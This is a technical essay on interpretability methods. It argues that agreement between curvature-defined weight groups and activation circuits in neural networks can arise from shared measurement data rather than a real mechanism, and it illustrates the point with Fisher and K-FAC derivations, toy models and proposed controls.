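# Shared data as a confound when curvature-defined weight groups agree with activation circuits

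## Weight groups, activation circuits and the data behind each

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does by the computations inside it. A network's weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. Most work in the field is on activations, which researchers record and change to see how the output changes. A smaller body of work studies how small changes to the weights affect the loss, the number that training minimises.

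The two approaches sometimes identify the same parts of a network. For example, the components whose weights the loss constrains most tightly may also be those whose removal does the most damage. Researchers usually run both methods on the same inputs, and those inputs alone may produce part of the agreement. Yet researchers often treat the agreement as evidence of a real mechanism because it comes from two different methods.

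### Loss, curvature and weight groups

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the correct output, or label. In a language model $x$ is a stretch of text and $y$ is the next token, a word or word fragment. The model assigns a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ to each possible label, and the usual loss adds up how badly it did on $N$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)$$

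The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the loss along every weight. Training repeats the step $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\nabla L(\theta_t)$, with $\gamma$ a small step size, until the slope is close to zero. From there on the curvature matters more. The Hessian $H=\nabla^2 L(\theta)$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and for a small displacement $\delta$ away from a minimum $\theta^*$

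$$L(\theta^*+\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta .$$

Moving the weights in the direction $\delta$ raises the loss steeply if the right-hand term is large, but barely changes it if the term is near zero (a flat direction).

The Fisher matrix is a close relative that measures how fast the predictions change, whether or not they get worse. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, write it as

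$$F(\theta) = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x_n)}\!\left[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x_n)^\top\right].$$

The labels here come from the model's own predictions, so the formula needs inputs but no observed labels. The name for it below is the model Fisher. For the usual losses it approximates the Hessian, and the approximation improves as the model fits its data better. Many programs compute something else, the empirical Fisher, which puts the observed labels back in:

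$$\tilde F(\theta) = \sum_n \nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)^\top .$$

Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sampling estimate of the model Fisher and is not guaranteed to capture curvature. Statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for what machine learning researchers call simply the Fisher, so a paper's formula is a better guide than the name to which matrix it uses.

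The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a theory of statistical models with partly redundant parameters. It measures how many weight directions the data pin down near the trained weights. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss lies within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. Then

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\ \epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon),$$

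which means that the volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a small example. Take two weights $u$ and $v$ with loss $(u+v)^2$. Changes that cancel leave the loss at zero, so the low-loss region is a strip whose area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$, and $\lambda$ is one half although there are two weights. In the simplest case, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that matter. A direction along which the loss rises only as a fourth power adds a quarter, and a wholly free direction adds nothing.

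No one can compute that limit exactly for a large network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by drawing many weight settings near the trained ones, averaging the increase in loss on a sample of data, and scaling the result. They warn that the true value in a transformer is unknown, and they trust the ranking of the estimates more than their size.

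A weight group is a set of weights, or a direction in weight space, that a researcher picks out because the loss curves in a distinctive way along it. There are several ways to get one from the quantities above:

- The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives the steepness along it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort the approximate eigenvectors of individual weight matrices from steep to flat and treat bands of them, such as the top tenth or the bottom half, as groups.
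- The trace of a curvature matrix, the sum of its eigenvalues, reduces a whole component to one number. Ji and colleagues compute it for each of the 144 components of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.
- Wang and colleagues let only one component's weights vary and estimate an LLC for that component. Repeated through training, this gives each component a curve, and a clustering algorithm sorts components with similar curves together.

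Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) use a related method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They take the gradient of the difference between one example's output and another's, and learn a set of weight directions such that a few are enough to reconstruct each gradient. Because the method uses first derivatives rather than second derivatives, its results are relevant to curvature-defined groups only by analogy.

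The quantities differ in what they take from a dataset. Two groups of researchers remove the labels by replacing the ordinary loss with the distance between the altered model's outputs and those of the trained model. Bushnaq and colleagues call this the behavioural loss and use squared distance. Ji and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both choices make the trained weights an exact minimum, as the theory of the LLC requires. Wang and colleagues go further in one appendix and compute a Fisher matrix over whole passages generated by the model.

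| Quantity | Inputs at measurement time | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of the usual loss | dataset | observed |
| Model Fisher | dataset | drawn from the model |
| Empirical Fisher | dataset | observed |
| LLC on the usual loss | dataset | observed |
| LLC on distance from the trained model's outputs | dataset | none |
| Fisher over generated passages | text from the model | same text |

Only the quantity in the last row needs no dataset when it is measured. Wang and colleagues computed it only for the entire model, not for single components, and dropped it after finding that its trace largely followed the Hessian's but was noisier. It therefore produced no weight groups to compare with circuits.

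### How researchers find an activation circuit

An activation circuit is a set of network components that researchers have identified, by measuring or intervening on their activations, as responsible for a behaviour. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, these components are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Every component takes a vector called the residual stream as input, computes an output and adds it back to the stream. Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can delete or replace one of them and still run the rest of the network.

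Deleting a component is called ablation. Zero-ablation sets the component's output to zero and measures how much the predictions change. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input. All three average the effect over a dataset, and mean and resampling ablation also take the replacement value from data. Ablating one component at a time can miss a role that several components share. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than the total from removing each head separately.

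Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to bring about that answer. The direction of the swap also affects which components are found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when several components must all work in series, corrupting activations in a good run finds every one of them, while restoring good activations in a corrupted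 run finds only the output.

Finding a full circuit takes several such steps. Ji and colleagues did this in Pythia-1B without using curvature. They gave the model strings of nested brackets and scored whether it predicted the right closing bracket. They zero-ablated each of the 144 components, then restored components one at a time to an ablated model until it had recovered 80% of the intact model's preference for the right bracket. They then used attention patterns, further patching and probes (linear maps that read a quantity off the activations) to assign roles to 26 components across five stages, from encoding the bracket to choosing the answer.

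### Scoring agreement

An agreement score is any number that compares weight groups with circuits. If both methods give every component a number, the natural choice is a rank correlation. Spearman's version ranks the $n$ components by each measure and, when there are no ties, takes the differences in rank $d_i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Ji and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.64 between the LLC estimates of the 144 components and the effects of zero-ablating them at the end of training.

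If each method returns a set, the usual score is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Turning a list of scores into a set requires a cut-off, and the index depends on which cut-off is chosen. Circuits are also unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that, for one simple task, changing how the discovery method combined its scores and replaced activations produced an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. A low overlap between a weight group and a circuit may therefore reflect the circuit's instability, so it helps to check how stable the circuit is before attributing the low overlap to the weight group.

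The adjusted Rand index suits the case in which both methods sort all components into classes, for example heads by the shape of their LLC curve and the same heads by function. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) explains the calculation. Go through every pair of items and count the pairs on which the two sortings agree, either both putting the items together or both keeping them apart. The plain Rand index $RI$ is the share of such pairs. The adjusted version subtracts what random sorting would give,

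$$ARI = \frac{RI - \mathbb{E}[RI]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[RI]},$$

so that identical sortings score 1, random ones average 0, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

That correction only accounts for the agreement expected if components were assigned to classes at random. Two measurements that respond to the same inputs do not assign components at random, so they can agree well above this baseline even if neither has found a mechanism. A small p-value on a rank correlation has the same limit, because the test compares the observed ordering with shuffled ones.

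### Three roles of data

Comparing curvature-defined weight groups with activation circuits involves data at three points. The training set shaped the weights. The curvature inputs are the examples over which a researcher averages the Hessian, the Fisher matrix or the sampled loss. The circuit inputs are the examples on which the researcher ablates or patches.

The training set is not a confound. Suppose a network trained on source code develops a head that tracks open brackets, and both methods identify that head. Training on code caused the head to form, which in turn caused both methods to find it. With different training data, there might be no such head and nothing for the methods to agree on. That doesn't weaken the finding, because researchers who want to know what a network learned expect its training data to be the ultimate cause.

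The inputs used for a measurement can change the result even when the weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues show this in a small two-layer language model with two induction heads, which continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. At the end of training, the two heads had almost the same LLC on the pretraining distribution. When the researchers estimated the LLC on computer code instead, using the same weights, one head scored clearly higher than the other.

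This sensitivity need not be an error. Wang and colleagues examined the passages on which ablating each head hurt most, and found more punctuation and syntax in those for the higher-scoring head, as its score on code had suggested. Likewise, a bracket circuit will show up only on text with brackets. A commenter on a post discussed below argued more generally that the same weights may be safe on one kind of problem and unsafe on another, so any account of a model's safety must include its inputs. Sensitivity to the data becomes a problem only when the same choice of inputs biases both measurements in the same direction.

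A comparison has matched inputs when the researcher computes curvature and the circuit on the same dataset, and crossed inputs when the researcher uses a different dataset for each. Ji and colleagues use matched inputs, and state that their curvature measurements "share their inputs with the ablations". Both measurements use synthetic strings with four kinds of bracket. These strings are separate from Pythia-1B's training set, the Pile, which is a large collection of mostly natural text and code. The researchers had picked the candidate circuit components using strings with only two kinds of bracket.

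### Two routes to agreement

The objection is easiest to see as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means "affects":

```
training set  →  mechanism in the weights  →  curvature score AND circuit score  →  agreement
shared inputs →  drive on each component   →  curvature score AND circuit score  →  agreement
```

The upper line shows the explanation researchers hope for, in which a component is important, so changing its weights raises the loss quickly and removing it makes the predictions worse. The lower line shows the confound, which is shared data.

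In a single comparison, every component is measured on the same inputs, so the inputs alone cannot make some components score higher than others. Components differ in their drive, meaning how large their activations are on these inputs and how strongly later layers respond to them. A component with a large output on the chosen text tends to have steeper curvature, for algebraic reasons, and removing it also tends to have a larger effect. Both can happen even if the component doesn't do the job the researcher has in mind.

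The two routes are also not fully separate, because the drive on a component depends on the weights as well as the inputs. Training may have given a component large activations because it does something useful. An agreement score of 0.64 could come from the mechanism, the drive, or both, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

Two very different methods will still agree if both measure the same peculiarity of a shared data sample. Wang and colleagues compare the LLC with the trace of the Hessian. The trace uses second derivatives at a single weight setting, while the LLC uses first derivatives at many nearby ones, so they consider correlated mistakes less likely and any agreement non-trivial. Their argument is fair for estimation errors, but it does not cover influences that come from the data.

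Telling the routes apart requires changing one line of the diagram without changing the other. A fresh sample (new examples from the same distribution) or a distribution shift (new examples from a different one) changes the inputs. An untrained baseline (the same analysis on a network of the same architecture with random weights) removes anything learned. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between inputs and correct answers.

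### Why weights looked like a way out

Much of the interest in weight-based methods comes from doubts about activation-based ones. In Apollo Research's January 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argue that methods which break down the activations of single layers are likely to find "features of the activations, not features of the model". They use the first term for patterns that help describe the activations statistically, and the second for the quantities that the model uses in its computations.

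The simplest example in the post is a model that takes two numbers and computes something from them. In the data the two numbers always fall on a complicated curve, but the model has not learned this and treats them as independent. Anyone who studies its activations will see the curve, or a transformed version of it, and may mistake it for something the model knows. Real datasets contain far more such regularities than a finite model can learn to use, and all of them leave traces in the activations. In another example, ten neurons together compute the square of a number. Later layers read only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations, and nothing in the activations distinguishes that direction from the others. According to the post, the choice of data also affects what one finds. For example, features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations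 of a few learned directions, depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder.

Weights seemed to avoid this problem because in a sense they are the model, and the post lists decomposing them as one possible remedy. Chrisman and colleagues argue that activations show which features a network computes but little about how it computes them. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) repeats a common version of this argument, that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

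Curvature is a property of the loss, which is a sum over examples, so it depends on the data as well as the weights. Merullo and colleagues call their measure "a dataset-average of curvature", in their case over about 20 million tokens from the training mixtures of the model they study. A direction can look flat because the network doesn't use it or because no example in the sample does. A pattern in the data that misleads an analysis of activations can therefore also affect the Hessian. Some newer work deliberately stops keeping weights and activations separate. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds weight components and activation features from one shared representation, on the grounds that this makes the components easier to interpret and the method practical in larger models. That may well be true, but agreement between those components and an activation circuit is then partly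 a result of how the components were built.

One commenter on the post raised an objection that bears directly on circuits. The commenter argued that researchers can already tell a feature of the dataset from a feature of the model by changing the feature in the middle of a run and seeing whether the output responds as expected. If the model ignores a curve in the example, altering the activations along the curve's pattern should have no special effect. Another reader thought that removing a feature was more or less enough to show whether the model uses it. The reply in the thread was that such tests give some signal but are not demanding enough. They cannot distinguish a true feature of the model from a direction that is merely close to one, and it is unclear what output to expect after the change. A different commenter held that features people can understand are worth having even if the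 model divides things up differently. When asked how strong the argument was, the post's defenders agreed that it was not conclusive, which was why the title said "may be".

Researchers find activation circuits by intervening on the model, which gives strong evidence that the circuits reflect structure the model uses, not just structure in the data. Ji and colleagues, for example, identified a subspace of activations that seemed to hold the stack of open brackets and removed it from the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. Removing structure that was present in the data but unused by the model would have had as little effect as removing the random subspaces.

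Circuits therefore do more than describe the dataset, but interventions don't remove the dataset's influence on how components are weighted. An ablation effect is an average over the circuit inputs, so it will be high for components those inputs use heavily and low for components they rarely use, however much those components matter on other inputs. A curvature score averaged over the same inputs has the same bias.

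## Mathematical reasons the two can agree without a shared mechanism

Curvature matrices average over inputs, and for a single layer we can calculate exactly what those inputs contribute. The calculation also shows when a weight group and an activation-based group must coincide, regardless of what the network has learned.

### The Fisher matrix of one layer

A layer with weight matrix $W$ maps its vector of input activations $a$ to the output $s = Wa$. Backpropagation computes $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$. The weight $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $g_i a_j$. A weight therefore has a large gradient only if its input is active and the loss is sensitive to its output.

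The Fisher matrix contains the average product of every pair of these gradients. For weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ the product is $(a_j a_l)(g_i g_k)$, with one factor from the activations and one from the gradients. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, write the matrix for the whole layer as

$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\left[a a^\top \otimes g g^\top\right].$$

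Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. The formula gives the model Fisher as an average over examples, whereas the earlier formula used a sum. It is for a fully connected network. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, which adds cross terms between positions, but each term still combines an activation part with a gradient part.

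The trace of this matrix is $\mathbb{E}\left[\|a\|^2\|g\|^2\right]$, the average of the squared size of the layer's input times the squared sensitivity of the loss to its output. This is close to what the previous section called the drive on a component, and it explains why large activations on the chosen text accompany steep curvature.

The full matrix is far too big to store for a real layer. Martens and Grosse wanted to use it to speed up training, so they replaced the average of the product with the product of the averages:

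$$F_W \approx A \otimes G, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top].$$

This method is called Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature, or K-FAC. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\gamma$, then the weight direction $vu^\top$ is an eigenvector of the approximation with eigenvalue $\alpha\gamma$. High-curvature weight directions therefore pair an input direction in which activations are large with an output direction to which the loss is sensitive.

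The matrix $A$ is computed from activations alone. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main directions in a set of activations, diagonalises the same matrix, apart from subtracting the mean. Merullo and colleagues use K-FAC to get the approximate eigenvectors that they sort into bands, so $A$ is one of the two matrices used to define their weight groups. If a researcher compares those groups with structure found by PCA on the same inputs, some of the agreement doesn't depend on the network's weights in that layer.

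Martens and Grosse call their step "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions. It would be exact if the products of activations were statistically independent of the products of gradients, or if the activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian. They tested it on a network with five hidden layers of 20 units each, partly trained on downscaled images of handwritten digits. The approximation reproduced the coarse structure of the exact matrix. Its total error over the middle four layers was 2,894.4, below the upper bound of 4,134.6 that they computed from the non-Gaussian part of the statistics.

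K-FAC ignores whether a component's input and gradient are large on the same examples, which matters for circuits. For example, a component's input might have squared length 1 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, and its squared gradient might also be 1 on half and 0 on the rest. The exact trace is 1/2 if the two halves are the same and 0 if they are opposite, but K-FAC gives 1/4 in both cases. In the first case, the component is active exactly when the output depends on it. Circuit researchers look for components like this, and K-FAC cannot distinguish them from components that are active only when the output does not depend on them.

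### Four correlated inputs

A very small model is enough to produce perfect agreement with no mechanism at all. Let $y = Wx + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each output, independent of the input and of the other outputs. For one row $w$ of $W$, the gradient of the log-probability is $\varepsilon x$, with $\varepsilon$ now the noise in that row's output. The row's Fisher matrix is therefore

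$$F_w = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = \Sigma,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs (with mean zero). The weights do not appear in the answer. Any $W$, trained or random, has the same Fisher matrix.

Take four inputs, each with variance 1. Inputs 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, inputs 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs are uncorrelated:

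$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 & 0\\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0.8\\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

To group weights by curvature, we link two weights when the Fisher matrix has a large entry for the pair. This gives the groups {1,2} and {3,4}. The eigenvectors give the same groups. The one with the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, moves weights 1 and 2 together, and the next, with eigenvalue 1.8, moves weights 3 and 4 together.

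The activation-based method groups inputs by how their contributions to the output correlate. Input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the correlation between contributions $i$ and $j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}$, with the sign flipped if the two weights have opposite signs. Its absolute value doesn't depend on the weights, as long as none is zero. With weights 0.5, −2, 1 and 3, for instance, contributions 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.9. Grouping contributions by absolute correlation gives {1,2} and {3,4} again.

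Correlation is a weaker kind of evidence than intervention, so it is reasonable to ask whether ablation would do better. Removing contribution $i$ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of $w_i^2/2$ on average. Removing $i$ and $j$ together changes it by

$$\tfrac12 w_i^2 + \tfrac12 w_j^2 + w_i w_j \Sigma_{ij}.$$

The last term is the part of the joint effect that the single ablations do not account for, and circuit researchers often take a nonzero value as a sign that two components work together. Here it is zero except for the correlated pairs. With the weights above, it is −0.9 for inputs 1 and 2 and 2.4 for inputs 3 and 4. Grouping by ablation therefore gives the same result as grouping by correlation, again because of the input covariance.

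Changing the data without changing the weights reveals the confound. If inputs 1 and 3 now correlate at 0.9 and inputs 2 and 4 at 0.8, both groupings change to {1,3} and {2,4}.

| Curvature inputs | Circuit inputs | Weight groups | Contribution groups | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first pairing | first pairing | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,2}, {3,4} | 1 |
| second pairing | second pairing | {1,3}, {2,4} | {1,3}, {2,4} | 1 |
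| first pairing | second pairing | {1,2}, {3,4} | {1,3}, {2,4} | −0.5 |

With crossed inputs, the two sortings agree on only two of the six possible pairs, {1,4} and {2,3}, which both sortings keep apart. The plain Rand index is therefore 1/3. Random pairings average 5/9, so the adjusted index is $(1/3 - 5/9)/(1 - 5/9) = -0.5$. This value is less extreme than it looks, because four items can form two pairs in only three ways. Every mismatch scores −0.5, and a random pairing matches perfectly one time in three. A real comparison needs many more components.

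A fresh sample from the first pairing would not have revealed any of this, because the covariance would be almost the same and the index would stay at 1.

Rank correlations have the same weakness when the inputs differ in variance. If input $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, its weight has curvature $\sigma_i^2$ and zero-ablating its contribution has an effect of $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/2$. If the weights are random and unrelated to the variances, and the logarithms of $\sigma_i^2$ and $w_i^2$ are equally spread out, the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, slightly more than the rank correlation of 0.64 that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B. The similarity is not evidence that their figure arose this way, but it means that a correlation of that size needs a control before anyone attributes it to a shared mechanism.

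### What a second layer adds

Nothing in the one-layer Fisher matrix depends on the weights because nothing comes after the layer. Add a second layer, so that $y = VWx + \varepsilon$. The gradient with respect to the hidden vector $s = Wx$ is now $V^\top\varepsilon$, up to sign, and the noise is independent of the input, so the K-FAC factorisation is exact:

$$F_W = \Sigma \otimes V^\top V.$$

The first factor comes from the inputs and the second, $V^\top V$, from the network's weights. The entry of $V^\top V$ for two hidden units is large if both feed the same outputs. For example, if units 1 and 2 both feed the first output with weight 1, and units 3 and 4 feed the second, then $V^\top V$ links unit 1 with 2 and unit 3 with 4, regardless of how the inputs correlate.

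Whitening replaces $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, which makes all inputs uncorrelated with variance 1. If a researcher runs the same network on whitened inputs, $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix $I$ and

$$F_W = I \otimes V^\top V.$$

On whitened inputs, only the part of the curvature that depends on the network is left. The ablation effect changes in a similar way. Removing hidden units $j$ and $k$ together has a surplus effect of $(V^\top V)_{jk}(W\Sigma W^\top)_{jk}$, which becomes $(V^\top V)_{jk}(WW^\top)_{jk}$ when the inputs are whitened. The two methods can still agree about which hidden units belong together, but that agreement now comes from the weights.

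Wiring need not be learned, though, since a random $V$ also has a $V^\top V$. In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) showed that wide networks with random weights already have Fisher matrices with a few very steep directions and many nearly flat ones. Whitening removes the input correlations from the comparison, but the agreement could still come from wiring that was not learned.

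Whitening is also harder to apply deeper in a network. The Fisher matrix of the second layer is $W\Sigma W^\top \otimes I$, because that layer's input activations are $Wx$. Its activation factor mixes the data with the first layer's weights, so whitening the hidden activations would remove both the correlations in the data and something the first layer may have learned. In a nonlinear network, inputs can also depend on each other in ways that a covariance matrix doesn't capture, so whitening is only a partial solution outside the toy model.

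### Whether the Fisher matrix belongs to the model

*Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems from fly embryos to neural networks can perform almost optimally while many of their parameters vary widely. It describes the Fisher matrix as "a property of the model and not of the training data", except that training determines the weights at which the matrix is evaluated. If that were true without qualification, a researcher could not bias a Fisher-based weight group by choosing the inputs, which would rule out the confound.

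The statement is right about labels, since the model Fisher doesn't use observed labels, and about individual training examples. Bauer and colleagues estimated the Fisher spectrum of an image classifier with about 270,000 weights from 1,500 images, which by their account need not come from the training set. The estimated spectrum settled quickly as they used more images.

When averaged over inputs, the model Fisher is more accurately described as a property of a model together with a distribution of inputs than of the model alone. Bauer and colleagues define the matrix as an integral over the input distribution $P(x)$, so more samples from $P(x)$ only improve the estimate for that distribution. Martens and Grosse also define their Fisher matrix with respect to a distribution over inputs, and substitute the training inputs because the true distribution is unknown. In the four-input example,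 re-pairing the inputs changes the Fisher matrix even though the model stays the same.

### Correlated inputs in real datasets

The toy example matters because real inputs are correlated. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) examined the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ for typical classification datasets. After a sharp initial drop, a large number of small eigenvalues are spread evenly over an exponentially large range. Yang et al. call such a spectrum "sloppy", a term from systems biology for models in which some combinations of parameters hardly affect the fit.

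The Hessian and the Fisher matrix of networks trained on these datasets had the same kind of spectrum, but those of networks trained on unusual datasets with non-sloppy inputs did not. In a fully connected network with about 0.8 million weights, Yang and colleagues counted about 2,500 directions with appreciable curvature, or 0.3% of the total.

They also proved two results that connect the inputs to the curvature. The trace of the Fisher matrix, like that of the Hessian, is at most

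$$c\;\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\;\prod_j \|w_j\|^2 \;\sum_j \frac{1}{\|w_j\|^2},$$

where $w_j$ are the weights of layer $j$ and $c$ is a constant. The second result applies to one layer at a time. If the activations entering a layer are sloppy, then so is that layer's block of the Fisher matrix, because the spectrum of the activations, multiplied by the squared sizes of the later weights, bounds the spectrum of the block. This is the K-FAC picture again in the form of a guarantee.

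The bounds are only upper limits on how steep the loss can be. A network that ignores a prominent direction in its input can have much less curvature there than the bound allows. The experiments compare sloppy and non-sloppy datasets, but each network's training and measurement inputs came from the same kind of data, so the comparison changes both together. A spectrum also gives the steepness of each direction but not the weights involved. Two networks can therefore have identical spectra and entirely different weight groups, as in the example above, where re-pairing the inputs leaves all four eigenvalues unchanged.

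Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, worked out a simpler case in full. They noted sharp drops in the spectra of image pixels, bird sounds and text, although for text they used the activations of BERT, an older language model, as the features, so that spectrum reflects a trained network as well as the text. Their analysis is of linear regression. If $r_t$ is the vector of prediction errors after $t$ steps of training and $X$ is the matrix of inputs, then

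$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\,r_t, \qquad K = XX^\top/n,$$

with step size $\alpha$ and $n$ examples. The matrix $K$ depends on nothing but the inputs. Errors along its large eigenvectors disappear quickly and errors along its small ones linger, so the inputs largely determine the path that training takes.

Mao and colleagues studied why very different networks pass through the same small region of possible predictions during training. In their linear model, the number of dimensions of that region depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of $K$ decay, how large the true weights are relative to the initial ones, and how many steps training takes. Only the first of these three factors reflects input correlations, even in a linear model, and it matters less when the true weights are much larger than the initial ones.

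They also give a reason why a sloppy Fisher spectrum is no proof of sloppy inputs. Take a model with a single number $x$ between −1 and 1 as its input. One number has no other input to correlate with. If the model's output is a smooth function of $x$, a power series approximates it well:

$$f(x,w) \approx \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \varphi_k(w)\,x^k, \qquad |\varphi_k(w)| \le c\,R^{-k},$$

where $R>1$ measures how smooth the function is. The high powers contribute less and less, and the powers $1, x, x^2, \dots$ look increasingly alike when one evaluates them at the same points. The matrix of these powers (a Vandermonde matrix) has singular values that shrink geometrically, and the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix shrink with them. Some directions are flat because a smooth model cannot produce very different predictions at neighbouring points, whatever the dataset.

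*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) provides similar evidence from deep networks on synthetic Gaussian inputs with 200 dimensions. The inputs were almost uncorrelated in one case and strongly sloppy in the other. In both cases, a few dimensions captured most of the variation between models during training. They captured slightly less of it when the inputs were sloppy, though one would expect them to capture more if input correlations were the whole cause. This evidence concerns the networks' predictions during training, so it bears on curvature only by analogy.

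### Flat directions from dependent activations

Perfect correlation makes the problem worse. If inputs 1 and 2 in the toy model were always equal, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount would never change the output. The eigenvalue for the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) would then fall from 0.1 to 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the general version. Suppose the activations $f_j(x)$ entering a layer satisfy

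$$\sum_j c_j f_j(x) = 0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the dataset}.$$

Adding any multiple of the vector $c$ to a row of the layer's weight matrix then leaves the layer's output unchanged on every example. Each row has one such direction, so a single dependence among the activations creates as many flat directions as the layer has outputs. The loss stays constant however far the weights move along these directions, not only to second order.

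Exact dependence is rare in practice. If the activations along some direction have typical size $\sigma$, moving the weights by $t$ along it changes the layer's output by about $t\sigma$ and the loss by about $t^2\sigma^2$. A researcher who ignores loss changes below $\epsilon$ will therefore treat the weights as free over a range of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}/\sigma$, which is wide when the activations are small.

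An analysis of activations on the same dataset also finds no effect along $c$. Two runs never differ in that direction, so PCA shows no variation along it and patching along it changes nothing. New inputs that broke the dependence could change the results of both the curvature and activation analyses.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider that possibility and point out that training often penalises large weights. This pushes unused weights towards zero, so a trained network's output may not depend on a direction that never varied during training. The output is then more stable on new inputs, but the curvature doesn't stay at zero, because once the activations vary along $c$, changing those weights affects the output even if their trained values are zero.

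Gradients can be linearly dependent too, with a similar effect on the Hessian, although higher-order terms may keep the direction from being completely flat. A third case occurs when two attention heads in a layer attend to the same positions throughout the dataset. It is then possible to move part of what one head writes into the other without changing the output. The resulting flat directions link the two heads, and clustering heads by attention pattern also groups them. Both links disappear on text where the heads' patterns differ.

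### Agreement by definition

Some agreement would remain even with ideal data, because certain curvature scores and certain interventions measure the same thing. Ji and colleagues multiply a component's output by $1+g$, where $g$ is a number they call the gain, and let $K(g)$ be the average KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. At $g=0$ the divergence is zero and at its minimum, so its slope is zero as well, and for small $g$

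$$K(g) \approx \tfrac12 g^2 F_{gg}.$$

The second derivative $F_{gg}$ is the gain Fisher. Multiplying a head's output by $1+g$ is the same as multiplying its output weights by $1+g$, so the gain is a direction in weight space and $F_{gg}$ is the curvature along it. Scaling an output is also a standard intervention on activations. Shrinking the output by 5% has an effect of about $0.00125\,F_{gg}$, so a match between the measured effect and this value confirms a Taylor expansion but is not evidence about a mechanism.

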